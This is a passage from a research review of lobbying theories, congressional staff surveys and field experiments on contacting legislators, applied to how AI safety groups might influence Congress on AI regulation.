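If lobbying works by persuasion, a small group should visit undecided offices, because opponents are harder to persuade. An opponent who sees a 2% chance that a danger is real would raise that estimate to only 17% after a warning from an advocate with a 10% false alarm rate, and some opponents accept the facts but object to regulation in principle. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (De Figueiredo and Cameron 2019) presents a costly-signal model in which groups spend more as the legislature becomes more hostile,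 and lobbying records from American states largely support it. A group with little money can't keep up that spending for long. Where persuasion succeeds, members should change their public positions and, when there is a vote, their votes.

### Legislative subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as free help. Legislators have to work to influence policy, and they and their staff don't have enough time for all the issues they care about. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply policy analysis, labour, and political intelligence, such as a count of who is likely to vote which way. This help lets an office do more on an issue it already wanted to work on, without changing the office's goals.

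Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an aide has ten hours a week to divide between AI and health care policy. Given the member's priorities, the aide spends a fifth of that time, two hours, on AI and the other eight on health care. If *A* is the hours of work done on AI and *H* the hours of work done on health care, the aide's budget line is *A* + *H* = 10.

A safety group now delivers draft text and research that would have taken the aide two hours. The line shifts outward to *A* + *H* = 12. The aide still wants a fifth of the total to go to AI, which is 2.4 hours. The group has already done two of those hours, so the aide spends only 0.4 hours on AI and the rest on health. The group's two hours of work therefore increase the total work on AI by 0.4 hours.

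The group could instead offer an hour of its own work for each hour the aide spends on AI, perhaps by drafting an amendment with the aide. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it is closer to how lobbying usually works. Each hour of AI work now takes only half an hour of the aide's time, so the line becomes *A*/2 + *H* = 10. An aide who still spends a fifth of the week on AI gets four hours of AI work done.

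| Help from the group | Aide's own hours on AI | Total AI work | Health work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Two hours of finished work | 0.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| An hour for each hour the aide spends | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The group spends two hours in both cases but gains five times as much by matching. The result also depends on how readily the member would trade progress on one issue for progress on the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The last row of the table assumes an elasticity of one. If the elasticity were two, the aide would respond to matching by moving time to AI, spending about 3.3 hours on it and ending up with 6.7 hours of work on each issue. With an elasticity of a half, the aide would cut back to 1.5 hours on AI and spend more time on health.

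A group can also give an office too much help. If it delivers five hours' worth of finished AI work, that is more than the aide wants, and the aide can't trade the excess for work on health. The aide therefore spends all ten of their own hours on health, and nobody in the office pushes the AI work. This could easily happen to a model bill that arrives without anyone to work on it with the staff.

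When a lobbyist gives an office finished work, the extra time the office spends on the issue is proportional to the share of effort it already gives that issue. Two hours of help would lead an aide who spends two of ten hours on AI to do 0.4 more hours of AI work, and an aide who spends six of ten to do 1.2 more. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies, ignore their opponents and seldom visit the uncommitted. Among equally keen allies, the best to help are those who get the most done, such as committee leaders with specialist staff.

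A group without election money can do all of this, because its research and labour are worth as much to an ally as a company's. But a company can pay for more of both, and Hall and Deardorff do not expect public interest groups to cancel out business influence. The two sides would mostly help different members, and AI companies would strengthen their allies without needing to argue with the offices the safety groups visit.

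The effects should appear in allies' draft text, amendments, speeches and negotiations with colleagues, and in their scrutiny of the executive branch. Hall and Miler (2008) used the same idea to explain why legislators challenge federal agencies even though doing so takes a lot of effort and brings them little reward. They argue that lobbyists reduce the effort required. On AI, lobbyists could supply questions for a hearing on how the Commerce Department tests models.

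Hall and Deardorff still expect direct lobbying to aim at changing a member's mind when the member has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Many members have weak preferences about frontier AI, but Congress seldom votes on it. A close floor vote on preemption could meet all three conditions, and undecided members would then be worth visiting. Constituents can also change what a member wants. Calls from worried voters should make an ally work harder and an opponent keep quieter, and might win over someone in the middle.

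The theory fits AI less well in one respect, because it assumes that lobbyists know who their allies are, and many members have no settled position on a new subject. A first round of meetings with uncommitted offices may be worthwhile to find the few that want to work on AI. After that, an advocate who believed the theory would stop visiting the rest. Allies may also lose interest sooner than advocates do. Hall and Deardorff suggest that when a bill's chances fall, a legislator with many interests will turn to something else, and a group with one issue will have to offer more help to keep the legislator working as hard on the bill.

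### Access and gatekeeping

Before an office can use an advocate's facts or labour, someone there has to agree to a meeting and decide whether the request deserves attention. *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* (Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that politicians lack time much more than they lack expertise. In its model, an interest group wants a favour that may or may not also serve the politician's interests. She would refuse without more information, and finding out for herself takes time. The group can ask her directly or pay a lobbyist to vouch for the request.

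A lobbyist is useful to a politician only if he turns some clients away, because she learns nothing from his backing if he represents anyone who pays. But once she trusts him, clients with bad requests will pay more for his help, which tempts him to accept them. A lobbyist who shares the politician's aims, or cares about her for personal reasons, finds this temptation easier to resist. He can therefore earn more from each client while taking fewer clients. Hirsch and colleagues found this pattern in records of lobbying for foreign clients, where lobbyists brought fewer clients to the politicians they were ideologically closest to.

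Staff ration attention in much the same way. A legislative assistant who recommends a meeting with the chief of staff is vouching for the visitor, and will be more careful next time if the meeting goes badly. Campaign contributions may help win attention even if they buy no votes. Hall and Deardorff suggest that a modest contribution can get a lobbyist's call returned, and that the lobbyist then uses the call to offer help to an ally.

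A safety group that cannot afford contributions needs someone the office already trusts, such as a former aide, a colleague of the member or a respected person from the district. Americans for Responsible Innovation has an advantage because it is led by a former member of Congress. An in-house advocate has no clients to turn away, but can still be selective about what to ask of an office. Advising an ally against a badly drafted AI safety bill might set the group back in the short term but make its next recommendation more credible. The right introduction may get even an opponent to listen, but it gives the opponent no new reason to agree.

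If this theory is right, connections should affect who gets meetings and how closely staff examine a request. They would affect policy mostly when an office accepts a proposal on trust.

### Telling the theories apart

The table sets out what each theory implies for a safety group with little money, and a finding that would count against it.

| Theory | Whom to meet | Can it convert opponents? | Where effects should show | Finding that would count against it |
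|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Members who need the little it can offer | Mild ones, for a large enough reward | Votes and provisions that follow contributions | Groups with nothing to trade regularly change what offices do |
| Persuasion | Undecided offices | Sometimes, with checkable facts or an unexpected messenger | Public positions and votes | Credible new information leaves undecided members unmoved |
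| Subsidy | Committed allies, especially on the right committee | No | Bill text, amendments, letters and hearing questions | Help increases the work of uncommitted offices as much as that of allies |
| Gatekeeping | Trusted intermediaries and the staff who control access | It may get a hearing, but seldom agreement | Who gets meetings, and which requests staff accept without much checking | Strangers get the same hearing as trusted contacts |

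More than one theory can be right, since an advocate may need an introduction to get into an office, a fact to interest the aide and then weeks of drafting to help produce a bill. Some of the most easily available evidence is ambiguous. Records showing that a group mostly met its allies seem to favour the subsidy theory, but Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns against drawing conclusions from whether groups lobby friends or opponents. Friends may be more willing to meet, and an office that looks like an old ally may be one that the group persuaded a year earlier. Field experiments avoid part of this problem because the researcher randomly chooses which offices to contact.

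Comparing members' votes with their lobbying contacts can also understate what lobbying does, as Hall and Deardorff point out. A group may give an ally a list of wavering colleagues and their objections, and the ally may then win them over, so their votes change although no lobbyist ever met them. Counting only ControlAI's own briefings would likewise understate its influence in Britain, where its supporters began introducing colleagues to the group.

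Bill text is better evidence of effort, but a paragraph that matches an advocate's draft doesn't prove that the advocate changed the policy. If the subsidy theory is right, the member already wanted something similar, and without the advocate the office might have written it later or less well, or run out of time.

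## What congressional staff say in surveys and interviews

Theories of lobbying disagree about what influences a congressional office. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports a survey that put the question to senior staff. In August 2016, the researchers emailed the chief of staff and the legislative director, or the nearest equivalents, in every House and Senate office. They got answers from 101 people in 91 offices, which is 9.6% of the people they invited and about one office in six. Some offices forbid their staff to take part in surveys.

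Democratic offices supplied 54% of the respondents but employed 43% of senior staff. Otherwise the respondents were similar to their colleagues on the characteristics the researchers could check, including how liberal or conservative their members were. The researchers could not check whether aides who make time for a survey also make more time for constituents and lobbyists. The sample also leaves out the legislative assistants whom AI groups usually meet first and the committee counsels who prepare bills for markup.

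### What aides think their constituents want

More than 80% of the respondents said their constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important in shaping their advice to the member. Far fewer cared about national opinion (20% of Democratic aides and 33% of Republican aides), so an AI group that brings a national poll to a meeting may not impress them. Information from unions mattered to 49% of Democratic aides and 7% of Republican aides, and information from party leaders mattered to 55% of Democratic aides and 21% of Republican aides.

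Aides have an obvious reason to tell researchers that constituents come first. As a partial check, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked aides which considerations other offices had raised when trying to win them over, and the answers were similar.

The researchers then tested how well aides knew what their constituents wanted. Each aide guessed what percentage of people in the district or state would support five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide emissions, repeal of Obamacare (the 2010 health insurance law), more spending on infrastructure, and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared the guesses with estimates of local support calculated from large national surveys and the make-up of each area's population.

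Aides were poor at guessing local support for policies. Their guesses ranged from 0% to 100%, although actual support for background checks, for example, was between 73% and 95% everywhere. Within each party, aides in places with more support for a policy seldom guessed higher than aides in places with less. The relationship between guessed and actual support was statistically significant in only two of ten comparisons, both among Democrats.

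When aides were wrong, they usually thought constituents were more conservative than they were. Of the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for carbon limits. On health care, every Democratic aide underestimated support for repeal and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Neither long service in Congress nor, for the most part, a close election made aides more accurate. Many seem to have assumed that constituents agreed with them. The guesses of aides who favoured a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 percentage points on infrastructure and 36 on guns.

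Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups made larger errors in estimating public opinion. So did aides whose members got a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that contact with these groups distorts an aide's picture of the public, but they call the correlations suggestive at best, since offices also choose whom to listen to. They also can't separate the influence of business from that of ideology, because every membership group on their list was liberal and every business group was conservative. The public was more liberal than aides believed on four of the five issues, so anything associated with more liberal guesses would have appeared to make aides more accurate.

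By the same logic, an office that hears mostly from AI companies might underestimate how many of its voters want AI regulated. That is a guess, because researchers don't seem to have asked aides what their constituents think about AI.

### Contributors and new perspectives

Few aides would admit that a campaign contributor had changed their thinking. The researchers therefore used a list experiment, which lets people respond to a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. They randomly split the aides into two groups. One group saw a list of four kinds of people: a business representative, a union representative, a staffer from the aide's own party and a staffer from the other party. The other group saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. Each aide reported how many on the list, but not which ones, had given them a new perspective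 on a policy before Congress in the past year.

An aide who answers "three" could mean any three entries, so the answer doesn't reveal which ones. Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should agree with the same number of the first four entries on average, so any difference between the averages should come from the fifth. Aides given the short list agreed with an average of 2.84 entries, and those given the long list agreed with 3.30. The difference before rounding was 0.454, which implies that about 45% of senior aides had gained a new perspective after talking to a contributor.

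The 45% estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 98%. Even if no aide had agreed with the fifth entry, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The estimate may also be too low, because an aide who answers "five" reveals that they agree with every entry. Aides given the short list agreed with nearly three of its four entries on average, so a fair number of those given the long list may have agreed with all five, and some of them may have given a lower number to be safe.

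In their summary, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say these aides changed their opinion about legislation after a contribution. But the survey question was only about gaining a new perspective after a conversation with a group, and the group's contribution may have had nothing to do with it. An aide could learn something useful from a hospital association without knowing that it had given the member money. The result is therefore as compatible with persuasion as with exchange.

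The short list is more encouraging for an AI safety group with no money to give. Aides said that, on average, nearly three of the four kinds of people on it had given them a new perspective within a year, and none of the four entries refers to money. But a new perspective may never reach the member of Congress, let alone change a vote.

### How offices count and weigh messages

Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, according to testimony by Noveck (2025). That is more than 400 a day for each member. In a survey that Neblo (2025) described to a House subcommittee, 22% of adults said they had contacted their member in the past year, but he thinks the true figure is closer to one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity. People who write or call tend to be better educated. IDEA (2025), an institute at Ohio State University, asked 219 people who had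 contacted Congress how they did it. Half had sent an email, 16% had gone to a town hall meeting and 14% had called the Washington office.

In 2017 Hertel-Fernandez and his co-authors interviewed 18 senior aides, most of them chiefs of staff, about what happens to these messages. Offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database. They sort the messages by subject, count how many people are for and against a bill, and screen out people who aren't constituents. Staff often include the tally when they recommend to the member how to vote. They also review the week's most common subjects when the office sets its priorities. Offices rarely commission polls, and one chief of staff said their office could not afford them.

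The 2016 survey included an experiment on how much weight aides give to letters. The researchers asked each aide to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters, whether they supported the bill, whether their wording was similar, and who had written them. Aides then rated, on four-point scales, how likely they were to mention the letters to the member, how much the letters would count in their advice, and how well the letters represented local opinion.

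The writer's identity mattered most when aides judged how representative the letters were of their constituents. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought them at least somewhat representative, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. More than a third of the aides who read about the citizens' group thought its letters were not at all representative. Aides also seemed more willing to mention the employees' letters and to rely on them, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

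The next table shows how the number and wording of the letters changed the average ratings, in points on the four-point scales.

| Change in the letters | Likelihood of mentioning them | Weight in advice | Seen as representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 letters instead of 2 | +0.92 | +0.55 | +0.46 |
| 200 letters instead of 20 | +0.44 | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Similar wording instead of different | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.02 (not significant) |

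The increase of 0.44 is only weakly significant. On these figures, a group gains a lot by finding twenty people in a district who will write their own letters, and much less by finding the next 180. A volunteer group such as PauseAI US could plausibly find twenty such people in many districts.

These results are fragile, however. Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version of the writers' identity, so one aide's answer could move a percentage by three to six points. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses. The letters were also hypothetical, and an aide who says they would mention twenty letters may forget them in a week when the office receives three thousand.

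In the interviews, aides were dismissive of form emails that advocacy groups organise online. One office replied to such an email, and the constituent answered that they had never written. House offices receive these campaigns through a separate channel, which was meant to make them easier to sort but may also make them easier to ignore. Aides paid more attention to people who had made some effort by coming to a town hall, visiting the office or writing in their own words.

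Surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how congressional offices work, had similar results. In 2011 the great majority of staff told the foundation that visits from constituents, mail, and questions at town halls would have at least some influence on an undecided member. They said the same of contact from a constituent who speaks for others. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite another finding by the foundation that more than 90% of staff considered constituent contact important in deciding an office's position.

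Advocacy groups can take some practical advice from these findings, such as bringing a local person who represents others in the district. But "some influence" is a low bar, because it would be odd for an aide to say that voters had none. The question also concerns undecided members, and many members follow their party on a contested bill. The foundation's response rates were about 15%, only a little better than the 2016 survey's. The foundation has also criticised how offices treat the messages they get. Its chief executive, Bradford Fitch, complained that few offices were rethinking how they engage with constituents and called for more than just "answering the mail", according to The Fulcrum.

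### Whom offices call for advice

On most bills, an office hears little or nothing from constituents. The aides interviewed in 2017 said that they then contact people themselves, starting with "stakeholders", whom one chief of staff defined as the people who would be living under the law. For a bill affecting a particular industry, one legislative director first listened to the organisation that wanted it, then met industry groups and contacted organisations in the member's state. The director's staff then gave the member a memo listing the bill's supporters and opponents. Aides tend to go back to people they trust, and may consult them before a bill exists.

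This matters for AI because the companies that build frontier models are obvious stakeholders in any bill that regulates them, while a catastrophe could harm almost anyone, so an aide has no particular person to call about that risk. An office will probably call a safety group only if someone there already knows it, which supports Green-Lowe's case for meeting staff early. The interviews show that offices seek out advice, but 18 aides, only three of them from the Senate, are too few to establish how often.

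Staff have plenty of reason to want help. *Congressional Brain Drain*, by Furnas and LaPira, draws on the Congressional Capacity Survey, which questioned nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. More than 65% worked at least 50 hours a week, and 65% of senior staff worked at least 60. The average legislative aide dealt with two to six policy areas every day. About a third of legislative staff had not yet worked through a full two-year Congress, and 43% of all staff planned to leave before the current Congress ended.

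Aides who had served longer knew more about congressional procedure and important policy topics, regardless of the subjects they handled. Furnas and LaPira conclude that when experienced aides leave, members have to rely more on the lobbying industry. This inference is reasonable, and the shortage of time matches the assumption behind the subsidy theory. But data on hours worked and years served do not show whether an aide used a lobbyist's draft.

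### Surveys about AI

No 2025 or 2026 survey of congressional staff about AI is good enough to establish what aides know or whom they trust. Most collect opinions or predictions, and several omit the number of respondents.

The best-documented survey is Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), which the congressional news outlet produced with a public affairs firm. It covered 85 senior staffers, about a quarter of them in communications jobs. Only 25% thought Congress was likely to preempt state AI rules in 2026, while 70% thought it unlikely. Among Republicans, 38% thought it likely, compared with 11% of Democrats. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), from April, just 11% expected a federal AI framework to pass before the current Congress ended. With a month left, passage looks unlikely.

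Punchbowl News invites senior staffers to sign themselves up, so this sample of 85 isn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points. Nearly half of the November respondents had worked in Congress for ten years or more, which makes them very different from the second-year legislative assistant an advocate might meet.

Another series, CNCT Capitol Pulse, asks aides for their own views. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a column for congressional aides, reported that 57% wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted federal rules only. Support for the combination was almost identical in the two parties. President Trump was pressing for federal control at the time, early in 2026, so the result suggests that many Republican aides disagreed with him. But if the question used the word "reasonable", it made that answer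 more attractive.

The same series found that 86% of aides wanted the government rather than private industry to take the lead in regulating AI. HillFaith explains that this figure is a simple average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic ones. It can't be the share of all respondents, because the column gives higher figures for both age groups, 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones. The columns give neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. Aides who want the government to regulate AI may also be thinking of deepfakes or children's chatbots rather than the loss of human control that worries ControlAI.

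The consultancy Penta comes closest to asking where policymakers get their views. In *AI use surges among policymakers*, Hawkins (2026) reported that 27% of Penta's respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, which put AI level with experts and web searches. The 2,060 respondents included officials in the administration and federal agencies, so the figure for Congress alone could be quite different.

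If aides do consult chatbots, they can more easily check what a lobbyist tells them, which makes bluffing less worthwhile in Rasmusen's model. However, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), the Senate provides its staff with products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, all companies that the safety groups want Congress to regulate.

The Senate had not approved more capable tools, such as coding agents that complete whole tasks on their own. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told NPR that lawmakers were writing rules for technology many of them had never used. He has an interest in saying this because his members would like lighter rules, but the Senate did restrict these tools. A Senate aide who has used only chatbots may find it hard to picture agents breaking into another company's computers, so an advocate could usefully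 begin with a demonstration.

### Mail written with AI

There is no known good survey of how US congressional offices handle mail written with AI. Reporters have learned more about how the offices use AI themselves. The Washington Post (2026) reported that staff were using it to sort constituents' mail, write speeches and draft amendments. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* reports that Congress's rules allow a chatbot to help draft a reply as long as nobody tells it who the constituent is. Most of the staffers who spoke to the Post did not know the rules.

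The newsletter Keeping Pace warned congressional offices that lobbyists and advocacy organisations already use AI agents for constituent outreach, but gave no estimate of how much mail this produces. In Britain, Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reported that a caseworker with ten years' experience in a Labour MP's office said half of the emails the office received involved AI. She found them denser and harder to make sense of than ordinary emails. One caseworker's impression is weak evidence, and people asking an MP for help with a personal problem may use AI differently from people writing about a bill.

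In the 2016 experiment, aides gave less weight to letters that resembled each other, presumably because similar wording suggested that the writers had made little effort. A chatbot can now write two hundred different letters as easily as one, so varied wording no longer shows effort. Offices may respond by discounting email and giving more weight to phone calls, visits and town halls. That would help groups with committed local volunteers and hurt those that depend on online campaigns. Constituents who can only write would also find it harder to be heard.

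## Field experiments on contacting legislators and their staff

Aides may misjudge what influences them, or prefer not to admit it. Field experiments avoid this problem by measuring what legislators do. An advocate contacts a randomly chosen set of legislators about a real bill, and a researcher compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Because the choice is random, both groups should have about the same mix of supporters and opponents of the bill. Most of these experiments took place in state legislatures, on subjects such as veterans' benefits and school bullying. The main ones in Congress tested who gets a meeting, and whether help from researchers changes what offices write into bills.

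### The same facts from an advocate and a staffer

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. None of the lobbyists measurably increased support for a bill. The first experiment, in March 2016, is the most informative because the lobbyist met legislators in person. It covered 81 of the 99 members of the lower house in a southern state, and 16 bills to help veterans. All the bills had drawbacks. One would have reduced state revenue by cutting income tax for disabled veterans, and business groups opposed another that encouraged employers to give veterans paid time off on Veterans Day.

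The lobbyist was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature. He still attended meetings of its Veterans Caucus and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. The researchers randomly assigned him 24 legislators and chose four bills for him to discuss with each. He met 22. A caucus staffer was to give the same information to 29 other legislators and met 25. The researchers then checked which legislators cosponsored which bills.

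Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which nobody was assigned to brief them, 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate, and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer.

Much of the staffer's lead was luck, because two bills that many legislators would have cosponsored anyway came up too often among the staffer's assignments. Suppose, for example, that legislators cosponsor a popular bill 50% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. If popular bills make up 10% of the comparison group but 25% of the staffer's assignments, the cosponsorship rates will be 14% and 20% even if the briefings have no effect.

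Camp and his co-authors corrected for this by comparing legislators' decisions on the same bill, which reduced the staffer's estimated effect from more than 10 percentage points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10, so the true effect could be zero. The staffer's assignments covered 116 legislator-bill pairs, so a four-point effect would amount to about five extra cosponsorships.

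The advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to +3. He may have helped a little, but probably not as much as the staffer appeared to. The two estimates differ by 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if they are treated as independent, so chance could easily explain the difference too. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staffers may be more credible than outside advocates, which is plausible, but their data are not enough to establish it.

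The staffer had advantages besides his job title. He had briefed legislators for an earlier experiment in the same legislature, and *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) says that Zelizer gave those briefings himself as the caucus's intern. So the staffer was apparently one of the researchers. He knew what the experiment was testing and had met many of these legislators the year before.

### Emails that asked for a tweet

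The other three experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a northern state with a well-paid, year-round legislature. A lobbyist for a private college ran two of them, and the president of a trade association for colleges and universities ran the third. Both sought funding for student aid and campus buildings. Legislators can't cosponsor a budget line, so the researchers recorded which legislators tweeted their support.

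The first two of these experiments measured only what a research report added to a lobbyist's request. The college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, including those in the control group. Each legislator also received a one-page research report on one of the two programmes, chosen at random. In the first year, legislators tweeted support in 2.9% of cases without the report (six tweets) and 1.4% with it (three tweets). In the second year, the figures were 3.4% (seven tweets) and 2.4% (five tweets).

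In the last experiment, the control group heard nothing from the association's president, which made the test fairer. None of the 96 legislators who got the email tweeted, and neither did any of the 100 in the control group. The true response rate could still be as high as about 3%. Dozens of colleges were also meeting legislators at an "Advocacy Day" during the same campaign, so the control group had probably heard the case for student aid from someone else.

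A tweet is also an odd outcome to seek from a legislator who is negotiating a budget. One legislator replied, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair", which most lobbyists would count as a success. The researchers chose tweets because their partner at the college said they would be a big win that he could show his superiors, and because an earlier experiment had found that lobbying could produce them. Even so, these results mainly show that an emailed fact sheet seldom leads to a public endorsement. An AI safety group that sends a one-page summary to every office should expect similarly few endorsements.

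### Briefings from inside the legislature

Zelizer's earlier experiment in the southern state gives better evidence that information can matter. He approached 76 legislators and spoke to 74 in person, one by telephone, and the assistant of another. For each legislator, he had randomly picked four of that year's 16 veterans' bills. He explained what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. He told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

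Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had explained to them and 8.1% of the bills he had not. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the increase was 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), a rise of about 60% from a low base. He gained one additional cosponsorship for every twenty times he explained a bill to a legislator. Since he usually covered four bills in a meeting, that is about one for every five meetings, which a caucus staffer might consider worthwhile.

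Combining the two rounds of staff briefings, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives an increase of roughly five points, with an interval from about two to eight. This is a rough calculation, and the same person gave both rounds of briefings in the same building on the same subject.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often each legislator had cosponsored the same author's bills on other subjects. Among legislators who had rarely done so, a briefing made little difference. At an average level of past cosponsorship, 10.7% of briefed legislators cosponsored the bill, compared with 5.1% of those not briefed. He notes that better information can polarise a legislature, because it helps legislators take the side they already leaned towards. The result fits the advice to spend most of one's time with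 likely allies. It does not show whether he persuaded them or saved them the work of reading the bill.

One bill contained a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer pointed out the error in his briefings. Legislators who had heard about the error were about 17 points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected it by the time they voted. The finding rests on a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, and only about a quarter of the 76 legislators had been briefed on it. If the finding is right, an aide who learns of a mistake in an AI bill may continue to distrust the bill after the mistake is fixed.

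Information also spread between legislators, most of whom shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. Zelizer used this experiment and the following year's staff briefings to estimate that briefing a legislator's officemate had nearly 80% of the effect of briefing the legislator directly. This indirect effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, perhaps because legislators don't ask each other's advice until they have to vote.

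This gives some support to ControlAI's hope that lawmakers will persuade other lawmakers. But Zelizer studied lawmakers who chose to share a suite and were often friends. Members of Congress have separate offices, and having offices near each other does not seem to influence them much. Zelizer cites work by Rogowski and Sinclair, who used the random assignment of office space in Congress and found no important influence between neighbours.

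In a third experiment, members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills at their meetings. The discussions increased cosponsorship and votes for those bills, most of all among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Zelizer found that legislators were normally less supportive of a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's views were close to their own, and that discussion nearly eliminated this difference. The AI safety caucus that House members founded in November 2026 could be useful in the same way if its members discuss particular bills rather than only listening to speakers.

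### Restaurants and offices

An experiment in California had encouraged Camp and his co-authors to count tweets. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that asked a third of the state's legislators for a meeting in their capitol offices and another third for a meeting in a restaurant. The firm did not contact the rest. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or staff member to support a state policy and post about it on social media.

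Legislators whom the firm had invited to a restaurant supported the policy more often than the others. Those it had approached at the office were no more likely to support it than those it had not contacted. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the researchers put the restaurant's advantage at more than 25 percentage points, while Camp and his co-authors put it at 12. Some legislators declined to meet, so the two figures may measure different things, such as the effect of meeting and the effect of being invited.

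California has 120 legislators, or about 40 in each group, so a single post changes a group's result by 2.5 percentage points. Pamela Lopez, one of the researchers, is a partner in a consulting firm. The method worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, which matches Zelizer's results. The researchers think people are more receptive when they are relaxed and uninterrupted, and that asking someone to give up office time signals that the request is important.

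This would be difficult to repeat in Congress, because House and Senate rules generally forbid members and aides from accepting a meal from a registered lobbyist. An AI advocate could still meet an aide for coffee if each paid for their own, but nobody has tested whether that works as well.

### Calls, emails and local opinion

A lobbyist's telephone call may be no more effective than an office visit. Camp and his co-authors describe an experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents had an effect.

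Stronger evidence that constituents' calls influence votes comes from Michigan. Bergan and Cole (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015) randomly divided the state's legislators into a control group and three groups that were to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls about a bill requiring schools to have policies against bullying. A nonprofit health group telephoned people in the relevant districts, told them about a student who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Legislators in the three groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

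More calls did not produce more votes. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee 2020) concludes that on a little-known bill, a legislator may learn more from receiving any calls at all than from the number of calls. This agrees with the survey experiment in which the first twenty letters mattered more to congressional aides than the next 180. If so, twenty callers in each of ten districts would do more for PauseAI US than two hundred in one.

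Emails also worked in an earlier experiment, which Bergan published in 2009. Supporters of a New Hampshire coalition that wanted a law on smoke-free workplaces emailed a random selection of 120 state legislators. Porter Magee, who runs an education advocacy group, reports a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes but doesn't give its size. By 2017, congressional aides were telling interviewers that they dismissed form emails, so emails may sway legislators less today.

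Effects as large as 12 points deserve some suspicion. An experiment with 148 legislators will usually miss a small effect, and an estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. Journals also prefer to publish positive results. Camp and his co-authors also argue that legislators hear from lobbyists, party leaders, reporters and voters, and that these cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same decision.

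Constituents' opinions can also reach a legislator through a poll. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave the results for each district to a random half of the legislators. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who did not get the results. Few would probably have looked for the figures themselves. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a field experiment which found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

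These two findings suggest that a poll of a member's own district might correct an aide's wrong guess about local opinion, provided someone takes it to the office and explains it. A national poll does not correct that kind of mistake. AI groups could afford to run district polls in a few important districts.

### Who gets a meeting in Congress

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the best-known experiment in Congress itself, which tested whether donors get more access. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that supported a House bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the schedulers of 191 representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill, and asked for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of its local members. Everyone due to attend had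 given money to a political campaign, but the emails described them as "local campaign donors" to only 64 offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

| Most senior person the office offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
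| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Groups described as donors were not significantly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, but they were more likely to meet senior people. About 19% of them met a member or a senior aide, compared with 5.5% of groups described as constituents, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The tripling in the rate of meetings with members is less certain, because it rests on only five meetings for donors and three for constituents.

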